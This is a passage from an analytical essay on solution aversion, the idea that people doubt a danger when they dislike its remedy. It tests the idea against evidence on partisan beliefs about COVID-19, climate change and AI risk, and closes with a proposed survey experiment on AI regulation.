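A defender of solution aversion would point out that the experiments didn't give anyone the goal of defending an ideology. Researchers could give people that goal by asking some to write about why economic freedom matters to them and others to write about what they value in their party. Everyone would then read a warning that comes with a regulatory remedy. If solution aversion is right, belief in the danger should fall more after the essay on economic freedom than after the one on the party, at least among people who think their party has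 no position on the danger.

### Paying for accurate answers

Survey answers may not be sincere. A Republican who knows that the planet is warming might tell a pollster that it isn't, out of loyalty to the party. Researchers call this partisan cheerleading, and they test for it by paying respondents for correct answers.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid for answers to questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as whether the deficit rose under President Clinton. In one version, they also paid people who admitted they didn't know. Mother Jones quotes their results in *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013).

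Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that paying people for accuracy improves their answers mainly when they already know the right ones. They rewrote 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, most of them unknown to the public, as tweet-length messages and altered half to contradict the research. Participants judged which messages were true, and they lost as much money for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one.

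| Experiment | Subject | Payment per answer | Reduction in the partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, two experiments | Political and economic facts | Small | 55% and 60% |
| Bullock and colleagues, "don't know" also paid | Political and economic facts | Small | 80% |
| Rathje and colleagues | True and false news | Small | 30% |
| Stein and colleagues, first study | Unfamiliar research findings | $0.10 | 34% |
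| Stein and colleagues, second study | Unfamiliar research findings | $1.50 | 22% |

Payment always reduced the gap, but by much less when the claims were new. Someone who remembers what happened to the deficit can give the true figure instead of the partisan answer when paid to do so. People don't know whether an unfamiliar claim is true, so they judge it by everything else they believe. A forecast of future harm is more like an unfamiliar claim, because nobody can look up the answer. Most of the partisan gap over such a forecast would probably remain even with payment.

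A stake fifteen times as large had no greater effect. In the earlier illustrative model, a 34% reduction in the gap means that the ten-cent stake raised the strain of departing from the evidence by half. If the added strain were proportional to the money, the larger stake should have reduced the gap by nearly 90%. The two studies recruited people from different websites, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. More plausibly, ten cents was enough to stop the cheerleading, and most of the remaining gap reflected sincere belief. In the second study, bias cost participants an average of $7.20.

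Recent findings on partisan views of the economy are mixed. In an experiment run in several waves around the 2024 presidential election, paying participants cut the partisan gap in inflation expectations by roughly 70%. But PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that the political scientist Matthew Graham studied how Democrats and Republicans swapped their ratings of the economy after that election and concluded that they weren't just exaggerating.

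### Sincere beliefs about COVID-19

In *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) tested whether people reason more carefully about a virus that could kill them than about the deficit. They ran the study in July 2020 with 1,447 supporters of the two main parties. Before each question, participants chose one of five news sources and read a short article from it. Some earned $0.25 or $1 for a correct answer.

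Without payment, the parties differed by an average of 29 percentage points on five questions about COVID-19, and by 32 points on questions about climate change, unemployment and other political subjects. The smaller payment raised the share of correct answers about COVID-19 by 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the larger one raised it by 3 points. On the other subjects, the smaller payment raised the share by 5 points and the larger one by 4.

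Republicans were also 34 points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning source, and payment did not significantly change what people chose to read. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* reports that an earlier experiment by Peterson found the same. People who choose a news outlet that favors their side, even when they will lose money by being wrong, presumably trust it.

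This fits the prediction that if people trust their own side's judgment, party cues will leave a gap between the parties even when people are paid for correct answers. It fits motivated disbelief less well, since payment should discourage wishful thinking. But Peterson and Iyengar allow for both explanations. They say that people may distort what they read to protect their party's view, or may try to be accurate but rely on misleading sources.

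Supporters of solution aversion can also reply that a woman who hated lockdowns could have spent four months persuading herself that the virus was mild. By July she sincerely believed it, and a dollar wouldn't bring back the evidence she had dismissed in March. That explanation could well be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If payment needn't reduce the gap, a gap that remains after payment isn't evidence for solution aversion either.

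### Paid estimates of warming

Farjam and Bravo (2024), in *Do you really believe that?*, used payments for accuracy to study beliefs about warming itself. They recruited 902 Americans online in July 2022 and asked about half of them how strongly they agreed that temperatures in the United States had risen drastically over the last 100 years. These participants then estimated how much warmer one state had been in the 2010s than in the 1950s. An exact answer earned a $2 bonus, which fell to zero as the error approached 2 degrees Fahrenheit.

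Republicans agreed with the statement about 0.3 standard deviations less than Democrats did. The gap disappeared in the paid estimates, where Republicans' answers were 0.08 standard deviations higher than Democrats' (95% interval −0.12 to 0.28). About 15% of Republicans had strongly rejected the statement, but there was no comparable group in the estimates.

Farjam and Bravo suggest that some Republicans deny warming in public and accept it in private. If so, party loyalty explains their denial better than solution aversion does, because they believe in warming. But the average error was 2.9 degrees for Democrats and 3.3 for Republicans, and errors that large lost the whole bonus. Many people in both parties must have been guessing, so their similar answers may not reflect agreement. The two questions also differed in more than payment, since people answered one by saying whether they agreed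 with a statement containing the word "drastically" and the other by giving a number.

The other participants answered similar questions about race and crime, and there the partisan gap remained even with payment. Democrats rejected a link between a state's racial makeup and its homicide rate more than Republicans did, and their paid estimates were less accurate. So payment doesn't reliably eliminate partisan differences, and conservatives aren't the only people who hold on to a mistaken belief when it costs them money.

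A defender of solution aversion could accept these results but object that the experiments tested the wrong belief. Accepting a fact about past temperatures doesn't commit anyone to a carbon tax, so a conservative can admit that Ohio has warmed by two degrees and still resist the forecast that would justify regulation. None of the payment experiments attached a remedy to the questions, so they can't show whether payment shrinks the gap that a remedy creates.

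### Do people suspect the speaker?

Before the paid questions, Farjam and Bravo also asked participants how much they trusted the government agency that supplied the temperature data. Republicans and Democrats didn't differ significantly, so in this sample suspicion of the data can't explain why Republicans were less willing to say that the country had warmed. But source inference is mainly about activists who want a new law, and they are very different from an agency that keeps temperature records.

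Another survey experiment comes closer to testing source inference. It corrected false claims about the scientific consensus on climate change and attributed the corrections to different partisan sources. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest, were the most persuasive. Source inference predicts this result, but so does the party-cue explanation, at least among Republican readers. Solution aversion can also account for it, because a Republican who accepts climate change may lead readers to expect a Republican remedy.

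Asking readers how credible they find the speaker does not easily settle which explanation is right. Three online experiments on climate messages found that the source, the reader's party and the reader's existing beliefs all affected persuasion through perceived credibility, but the evidence suggested that people's motives shape their judgments of credibility as much as their other judgments. Thaler likewise found that people tend to trust messages that favour their politics. Participants in that experiment did so even though they knew they would have to look at the correct answers before collecting their pay, which left less room for self-deception.

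## Surveys and history outside the laboratory

If solution aversion matters outside the laboratory, people who dislike a remedy should be more likely to doubt the danger. This is true of COVID-19 and climate change, but the rival explanations predict it too.

### Lockdowns and fear of the virus

American conservatives worried less about COVID-19 than liberals did. This puzzled psychologists, because decades of research had linked conservatism with greater sensitivity to threats, including disease. *Why Conservatives and Liberals Are Not Experiencing the Same Pandemic* (Conway, 2020) describes three studies that compared two explanations. One was that the virus had affected conservatives less, since it struck liberal places like New York hardest at first. The other was that people's political wishes influenced how dangerous they thought the virus was.

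*Why are conservatives less concerned about the coronavirus (COVID-19) than liberals?* (2021) reports four studies, covering more than 3,000 people over almost ten months. The researchers asked people how threatening they found the virus, how much it had affected them, and what they wanted the government to do about it. They also tested whether conservatives were less worried because they had heard and trusted conservative messages about the virus. Differences in experience accounted for little of the gap in concern between conservatives and liberals. Policy preferences accounted for much more of it, and they also explained the gap better than messaging did. Of the six kinds of policy preference, the strongest results were for government-imposed social distancing.

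Conway suggests that conservatives played down the virus because a serious threat would justify government orders they disliked, which would be solution aversion. But liberals may have exaggerated the threat because it would justify orders they liked, and Conway acknowledges that the results can't show which happened more.

The gap between conservatives and liberals was smaller among people whom the virus had affected more. The earlier illustrative model can explain this. A woman who has watched a relative struggle to breathe would find it very hard to believe that the virus is mild (a high k), so disliking lockdowns would do less to lower her belief in the risk.

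### What mediation can and cannot show

Like Campbell and Kay's first study, these studies used mediation analysis. They used it to measure how much of the link between ideology and perceived threat remains among people with the same policy preferences.

Suppose conservatism has a correlation of −0.4 with perceived threat and also −0.4 with support for restrictions, while threat and support have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. (These numbers are invented.) Among equally conservative people, each standard deviation of support for restrictions goes with this many standard deviations of perceived threat:

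(0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.4²) = 0.52

Multiplying this by −0.4 gives −0.21, so by this analysis, policy preferences would account for 52% of the link between conservatism and perceived threat.

But we can swap the two variables and suppose that conservatives oppose restrictions because they think the virus is mild. By the same calculation, perceived threat then accounts for 52% of the link between conservatism and opposition to restrictions. The three correlations are equally consistent with either direction. A mediation analysis therefore can't show that disliking lockdowns made anybody less afraid. It can show that an explanation is compatible with the data, and it can count against an explanation if the expected link is missing, as it did with experience of the virus.

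The wording of the questions makes the reverse direction quite plausible. In *Social Psychological Measurements of COVID-19* (Conway, Woodard and Zubrod, 2020), people rate how well statements describe them from 1 to 7. One statement expresses support for federal measures restricting Americans' movement "to curb the spread of Coronavirus". Anyone who thinks the virus is deadly has a good reason to agree, whatever they think of government in general. Another statement expresses anger that the government would tell people where they can go, even in a crisis. That is a better measure of dislike for the remedy, though someone who thinks there is no crisis will probably be angrier.

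Policy preferences may also have done better than the other explanations partly because the questions about them resembled the questions about threat. *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* shows how much this resemblance can matter. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories predicted lower concern about the virus nearly twice as strongly as a general tendency to believe in conspiracies did (−0.32 against −0.17), and empathy for COVID-19 victims predicted greater concern much more strongly than general empathy did (0.55 against 0.30).

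Measuring people's dislike of government orders before the danger appears would help. If answers to a 2019 survey predicted who would fear the virus in 2020, that fear couldn't have caused the answers. General ideology partly works as such a measure, since most people had one before the pandemic, but it is tied to party and choice of news channels. The COVID-19 experiment with government and market videos avoided the problem of reverse causation by assigning the remedies at random.

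Earlier epidemics suggest that conservatives aren't always less worried than liberals. The Voter Study Group found that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats about Ebola. A defender of solution aversion could point out that one obvious response to Ebola was to restrict travel from Africa, which Republicans tend to mind less than closing American businesses. But a Democrat was president during the 2014 outbreak, so Republicans also had a partisan reason to think things were going badly.

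### One virus in three countries

Comparing countries can help separate the effect of the remedy from that of national politics. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,339 Americans, 644 Canadians and 1,283 Britons for *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*. They surveyed all three countries on March 24, 2020, and the United States and Britain again that December. The table shows the correlation between conservatism and perceived risk. A negative correlation means that more conservative people tended to think the virus less dangerous.

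| Country | March 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.36 | −0.54 |
| Canada | −0.26 | Not surveyed |
| United Kingdom | −0.02 | −0.18 |

In March 2020, British conservatives thought the coronavirus about as dangerous as other Britons did. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had ordered the whole country to stay at home the evening before the survey, while the United States had no national order. If strict government orders were enough to make conservatives doubt a danger, British conservatives should have been more doubtful than other Britons.

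Pennycook and colleagues attribute the difference to politics. Johnson mostly deferred to scientific experts, whereas President Trump compared the virus to flu and often contradicted his own advisers. Canada is a less clear case, because an earlier study found that its politicians had not played down the virus on Twitter, yet Canadian conservatives still perceived less risk. The difference between the Canadian and American correlations was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for age, income and other characteristics.

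There are still ways to defend solution aversion. Pennycook and colleagues didn't measure how strict the restrictions were or how much people disliked them, and British conservatives may object less to government orders than American ones do. British conservatives may also have found a lockdown easier to accept from Johnson, a Conservative, since Americans liked a climate policy more when their own party proposed it. If so, they would have had little dislike of the lockdown to affect their beliefs.

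When first surveyed, British conservatives had lived under the lockdown for less than a day. By December, after months of restrictions, they perceived somewhat less risk than other Britons. Solution aversion would predict this if people come to dislike a remedy more as it becomes more burdensome. However, the researchers had also shortened the set of questions about risk and reworded the ideology question to mention "left" and "right", which may account for some of the change.

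The study also tested whether people who reason well use that ability to defend their side. If they do, liberals and conservatives who are good at reasoning should disagree more than those who are bad at it. In March they didn't in any of the three countries, but by December there was some evidence that they did in the United States. So clever rationalization probably wasn't the main source of the early American divide, though people could still have believed what was comfortable without much reasoning.

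### Attitudes to containment in Austria

Solution aversion starts from a dislike of the remedy, so we also need to know where that dislike comes from. *Ideological polarization during a pandemic* (Dochow-Sondershaus, 2022) traced it almost from the beginning, using 24 rounds of an Austrian survey, each with about 1,500 people, between March 2020 and July 2021. The survey repeatedly asked whether the government's response to the virus was insufficient, appropriate or too extreme. The analysis grouped people by where they had placed themselves on the left-right scale early in the pandemic, so that people who changed their politics because of lockdowns couldn't distort the comparison.

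During the first lockdown, about 65% of people in every group, from left to right, called the measures appropriate. But by 100 days after the country's first case, people on the right were 7 percentage points more likely than people on the left to call the measures "too extreme", even though the government had lifted most of them. At 330 days the difference was 14 points, and centrists had also become more critical than the left. The groups moved closer together in 2021 as vaccines became available and restrictions ended.

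This would have been hard to predict from ideology alone. As Dochow-Sondershaus points out, someone on the right might welcome a lockdown as a way to keep order and protect the nation, or reject it as an attack on economic freedom. The populist Freedom Party supported strict measures at first, then turned against them within weeks. Right-wing Austrians also weren't especially devoted to free markets. They differed from the left much more on immigration and public order than on state intervention in the economy.

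So party leaders may have helped create the dislike of containment measures, which is what we would expect if party cues act through solution aversion. But the Austrian question was about the government's response, not the virus, so the answers can't show whether belief in the danger also fell.

### When the American parties split over climate change

Believers in free markets tend to be more skeptical about climate change, as Campbell and Kay's first study suggested. A meta-analysis by Hornsey and others, which Rode and Ditto discuss, found that political party and ideology were two of the strongest predictors of climate skepticism. Like the pandemic surveys, these correlations don't show which way the causation runs. But climate change has a longer history, so we can ask whether the doubts appeared when the unwelcome remedies did.

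In *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, Guber (2017) describes how Republicans once supported strict environmental laws. No senator voted against the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Congress expanded the law again in 1990, with 89 votes in favor in the Senate and a vote of 401 to 25 in the House. Jim Inhofe cosponsored the 1990 bill, and 25 years later he brought a snowball into the Senate to cast doubt on global warming.

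The 1990 law even used cap-and-trade to reduce acid rain, so Republicans didn't always object to that kind of regulation. A solution aversion theorist could reply that limits on carbon dioxide threaten far more of the economy. People can also see and smell smog, so in the illustrative model, denying it would be a much greater strain than denying the gradual warming of the planet.

Conservative opposition grew when international limits on greenhouse gases became likely. Scholars whom Guber cites think the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro prompted conservative think tanks to organize, because they feared for individual freedom and free markets. During the 1990s, conservatives fought what became the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with mandatory limits on emissions. They argued that it would damage the economy and also disputed the science.

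This sequence fits solution aversion fairly well. The threat of regulation came first, and the public split between Republicans and Democrats widened afterwards. By 2015, 89% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming would happen within their lifetime. The sequence also suggests that the later fight over a carbon cap-and-trade bill, which passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate, can't have started the divide, though it may have deepened it.

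But party politics changed over the same period. Republicans won the House in 1994, moderates became rarer in both parties, and Al Gore, the Democrat most closely associated with climate change, ran for president in 2000. Eventually a Republican could be criticized for accepting the science, even without proposing a remedy. When Mitt Romney said he believed in the basic science while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, critics warned that this was "political suicide".

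Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested the role of party politics in climate skepticism. They used data from nearly 200 opinion polls to measure skepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014, and used software to analyse news coverage over the same period. Skepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with messages from party leaders in the news, especially those from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans were reacting against the other party. A survey experiment on 3,000 Americans added evidence that such cues can cause skepticism.

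This is good evidence for party cues, but prominent Democrats who talked about climate change often also said what the government should do about it. A Republican who reads a news story about a Democratic senator's climate bill learns that Democrats care about the issue and that new regulation may be coming. With at most 56 quarters of data, it would be hard to separate the effects of the two messages if they usually appeared together.

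Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two scientific questions that divide Americans. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Tesler concludes that conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political leaders say about it. Solution aversion can also explain the contrast, since evolution isn't a problem and has no proposed remedies. Conservatives who follow the news will know more about both their leaders' opinions and the proposed remedies for climate change.

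In Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, people on the left were more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat, according to a 2015 Pew survey that Guber cites. American party leaders therefore can't be the whole explanation for this divide. But Britain's main parties broadly agreed on ambitious climate policies between 2006 and 2010, so a regulatory remedy doesn't automatically divide people along party lines.

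### Scientists who feared regulation

Even if ordinary Republicans learned to doubt climate science from conservative leaders, solution aversion could still explain why the leaders doubted it. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway make the best-known historical argument of this kind in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They follow a small group of American physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, who had been prominent in Cold War science. Members of the group disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, secondhand smoke and global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that these scientists saw environmental regulation as a step toward socialism and attacked the science because it seemed to justify regulation.

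Secondhand smoke and the ozone layer have almost nothing in common scientifically, so it would be a strange coincidence if the same few people had found the evidence weak in each case on its merits. The problems are alike in that governments proposed to solve them with regulation.

Still, the history doesn't show that the scientists deceived themselves, because a person can accept the evidence in private and dispute it in public to stop a law. Some of the opposition was certainly strategic. By 2002, political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate action without offending voters. Companies also had money at stake, and *Climate change denial skepticism*, a literature review, traces denial to both the energy industry and conservative organizations. Oreskes and Conway chose their scientists for having disputed the evidence. To find out how strongly fear of regulation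 leads to disbelief, we would also need to count the scientists who feared regulation but accepted the evidence.

Merkley and Stecula put more of the blame for public skepticism on liberal elites. They argue, in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on who is to blame for climate denialism, that cues from these elites prompted the polarization. The same debate includes the opposing argument that deniers are persuasive because they can tell a confident story, while scientists are cautious and bound by peer review. Both arguments could be partly right, since a skeptical physicist supplies reasons for doubt and a Democratic politician may give Republicans a motive to accept them.

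The climate researcher Mike Hulme objects more generally to treating disagreement about climate change as self-interested denial of evidence. According to Hulme, whom Guber quotes, people also disagree because they have different attitudes to risk and technology and different hopes for the future. His explanation seems right for many arguments over what to do. It is less convincing for the claim that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet, which is factually wrong regardless of people's hopes for the future.

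### How much could solution aversion explain?

The share of the gap that policy preferences account for in a mediation analysis can't be taken as the share that solution aversion causes, because other differences, such as which media people trust, can account for some of the same gap. In the American survey of March 2020, Pennycook and colleagues also asked people which news outlets they trusted. Once they adjusted for media trust, conservatism no longer predicted false beliefs about COVID-19. The correlations they report imply that the same adjustment would weaken conservatism's link with perceived risk from −0.36 to −0.18.

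Trust in news outlets can statistically account for half of the link between conservatism and perceived risk. If policy preferences accounted for 60% of the link in the same sample, the two shares would add up to 110%. The shares can overlap because people who trust Fox News also tend to dislike lockdowns, and each share includes what the two measures have in common. Trust may also be a result of the belief, since someone who thinks the virus is mild will probably lose trust in a newspaper that keeps calling it deadly.

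The real share due to solution aversion could therefore be much smaller than 60%, or even zero if people oppose lockdowns only because they think the virus is mild. Zero is unlikely, because in the experiments unwelcome remedies sometimes lowered belief in a danger. But the British survey of March 2020 suggests that even a very strict remedy doesn't always have this effect, and the Austrian survey suggests that people's dislike of a remedy can depend on what their leaders tell them. Solution aversion probably contributed to the American divides over COVID-19 and climate change, but these correlations don't show how much.

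## What surveys show about AI risk and AI regulation

In the United States, Democrats and Republicans disagree about both the danger of climate change and the remedies for it. On AI, they have so far disagreed more about the remedies than about the danger, which isn't what we would expect from solution aversion.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and another 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The officials said how they expected AI to affect 17 things between 2025 and 2050, including jobs, surveillance, mental health and the chance of a war between great powers. They also said whether the government should regulate AI, and whether each of 15 specific policies would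 benefit the country.

Republicans and Democrats differed significantly on only 2 of the 17 expected impacts, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic about both. But they differed significantly on 13 of the 15 policies, and Republicans were less supportive of all 13. On whether the government should regulate AI at all, the gap was about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, roughly twice the gap on either health or quality of life. A shortage of data about the impacts can't explain why the parties differed on so few of them, because each official answered questions on ten of the impacts but only five of the policies.

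If Republicans' dislike of regulation had lowered their belief in the danger, they should have expected less harm from AI than Democrats did, but they did not. They may still have been much more worried than Democrats if they had not disliked regulation, but nothing in the survey suggests this.

Support for regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap between them fell from 32 points to 16. A rough 95% interval for that fall is 5 to 27 points. However, the narrowing was not statistically significant in the researchers' own analysis, which used the full five-point scale and corrected for many comparisons. The two surveys also sampled different officials.

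We would expect these results if solution aversion has no effect on beliefs about AI, but also if the effect had not started yet. A remedy can lower belief in a danger only among people who connect the two. In 2023 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and about half of the officials felt too uninformed to make decisions about AI. Many of them may never have heard of a specific proposal such as licensing. The American parties moved apart on climate change after mandatory limits on emissions became likely, and Kafka and colleagues found that a partisan remedy can divide people over an issue they once agreed on. Hatz and colleagues warn that opinion on AI may also come to follow party cues.

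The survey also provides little evidence about the most extreme risks, because its 17 impacts did not include human extinction or the loss of control over AI systems. Campaigners for a pause usually have these dangers in mind.

### National polls by party

More recent polls can show whether Republicans and Democrats have started to disagree about the danger of AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), an NBC News poll (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* report how people feel about AI or how risky they think it is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) report views on regulation. Tech Brew (2025) gives Pew's figures on whether people trust the government to regulate AI effectively.

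| Source and survey date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
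| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | AI should face strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Tech Brew, 2025 | Trust the US government to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | −18 |

The Wisconsin result suggests that the parties still agreed about the danger in the summer of 2026. But each party's percentage includes everyone who thought AI "at least somewhat risky," so the two could be almost equal even if most Democrats thought AI very risky and most Republicans thought it only somewhat risky.

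The NBC question did divide the parties as solution aversion predicts, with Republicans less negative about AI. But people can view AI negatively without believing it is dangerous. They may dislike it because it fills the internet with bad writing, or because they dislike the people who run AI companies.

The gap between the parties is very different on the two questions about regulation, probably because answering the Annenberg question also involves judging the current government. A Republican who wants strict rules may hesitate to say that a Republican administration has done too little, or may think it is already doing enough. The Rutgers question doesn't mention the government's record, and the parties differ by only 5 points on it.

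Rutgers also found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. During that time, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who opposes slowing AI development. Dislike of regulation probably did not cause these changes, because majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation. Party cues are a better explanation, and they could eventually affect beliefs about how dangerous AI is too.

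Democrats favor AI regulation more than Republicans do but are less confident that the government would do it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that they were again the more doubtful party in February 2026. But trust also depends on who regulates. Tech Brew reports that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with about a third of Republicans. Yet 85% of Democrats in the Wisconsin survey thought AI was at least somewhat risky, so people can believe in the danger without expecting the remedy to work.

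Voters also don't yet see AI as one party's issue. In April 2026, 51% said Democrats would handle it better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). Political scientist Matt Levendusky thinks either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach (Miami Herald, 2026). If one succeeds, its preferred remedy may become a party cue.

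### Polls that ask about danger and remedies together

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 25% were not. Among the same respondents, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

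Only 14% didn't support the standards, so at least 11% of Americans (25 − 14) must support them without being concerned about human survival. They may worry about other harms, such as fraud or job losses, or think that companies should test a powerful product before selling it. Fewer than one American in ten opposed the standards, so solution aversion to this remedy could explain disbelief in the danger among at most that many people.

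A pause could provoke more resistance than safety standards, because many people who want AI to develop more slowly would not choose a full stop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said in October that AI was developing "too fast". When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If solution aversion affects beliefs about AI, we should look for it first among people who hear about a pause, rather than those who hear about safety standards.

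Believing that AI is extremely dangerous doesn't seem to make people treat it as an important political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, almost the same as the share among everyone else, about 5%.

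We would therefore learn very little about how dangerous people think AI is from questions about importance and priority, like those Kafka and colleagues asked. The poll also suggests that there is no party split because people who rarely think about AI policy have little need to protect themselves from its implications.

### Who supports slowing or banning AI?

Belief in AI risk and support for restrictions are positively correlated, as solution aversion predicts. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 Americans surveyed in mid-2023. They measured perceived risk by asking how far people agreed with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally".

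The researchers measured support for slowing AI with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. Three other statements covered bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on giving AI sentience. After adjusting for trust and demographic differences, the researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans.

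As with the pandemic surveys, this correlation doesn't show which way the causation runs.

Ideology provides better evidence. Left-right orientation made no significant difference to support for slowing AI, and conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did. Solution aversion requires people to dislike the remedy, so conservatives as a group didn't meet that condition in 2023. Individual conservatives with a strong free-market ideology may still have met it.

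Among people with similar trust in AI and the companies that make it, trust in government also predicted more support for both slowing and banning AI. Trust in AI technology predicted less support for both. The simple correlation between trust in government and support for either policy was close to zero. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and those who trust the companies tend to want fewer restrictions. Two of the three questions about trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the measure partly captures whether people think the remedy would work.

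### Choosing between regulatory proposals

A conjoint experiment is a way to find out which features of a proposal matter to people. Participants see pairs of invented proposals, with features that a computer has picked at random, and choose the one they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal had three features:

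- its purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply either nationally or internationally

The researchers can't tell from one choice why somebody made it. If somebody prefers a national safety law written by the government to an international innovation plan written by firms, any of the three differences could be the reason. But each person judged nine pairs, and across about 128,000 pairs, the proposals that favoured safety were just as likely as the others to be national or to come from firms. If people chose the safety proposals more often, safety must have been the reason.

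People chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When one favoured safety and the other innovation, about 61% of people must have chosen safety. Who would develop the rules and whether they would be international mattered only about a quarter as much.

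Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that left-leaning people would prefer government rules more strongly than right-leaning people, but found only modest differences. Ideology also didn't predict whether people thought AI required regulation at all. These findings are particularly relevant to solution aversion because the researchers measured ideology with questions about income equality, private ownership and the government's responsibilities, which are close to what Campbell and Kay meant by free-market ideology. The results combine seven countries, though, so the differences could be larger in the United States.

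Perceived risk mattered more. People who saw AI as a risk to society rather than an opportunity more strongly preferred safety over innovation. They answered the question about risk before they saw any proposals, so the proposals can't have affected their answers, and the experiment can't show whether a proposed remedy changes belief in the risk. Asking about risk again at the end wouldn't have helped much, because by then everyone had seen 18 proposals of every kind.

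### An experiment that could settle the question

Hatz and colleagues' survey also included an experiment, which varied whether officials first thought about children who might still be alive in 2100, rather than varying a remedy. Thinking about these children had no significant effect on the officials' views of AI.

In a test of solution aversion, everyone would read the same warning from the same scientist, for instance that AI systems may soon help amateurs to build biological weapons. A computer would then assign each person at random to one of five versions:

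1. no remedy
2. licensing
3. a pause
4. state control
5. a liability rule, which makes AI companies pay for harm that their systems cause

A liability rule lets companies build what they like without permission, so supporters of free markets may find it easier to accept than licensing. It has the same role as green technology in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. The control group would read about no remedy. A bipartisan committee would propose the remedies, so that participants could infer nothing about the scientist from them.

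The researchers would mainly ask participants how likely the harm is if nobody takes new action against it. They would ask separately how bad the harm would be, whether the remedy would work and whether it is acceptable. A week earlier, they would ask participants about their party, their views on markets and how much they dislike each remedy, among questions about unrelated policies.

Suppose half of Republicans believe the warning when it comes without a remedy, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change. The number of Republicans they need in each group is:

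(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when people are evenly split, and the 2 accounts for random error in both groups. Five groups would need about 7,850 Republicans. If the researchers also correct for comparing four remedies with the no-remedy version, they need about 2,230 per group.

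Showing that a remedy affects the two parties differently takes even more people, because the estimate depends on four groups instead of two, which doubles its variance. Detecting a 5-point difference between the parties in a remedy's effect would take about 3,140 people in each combination of party and version, or 31,400 across all ten.

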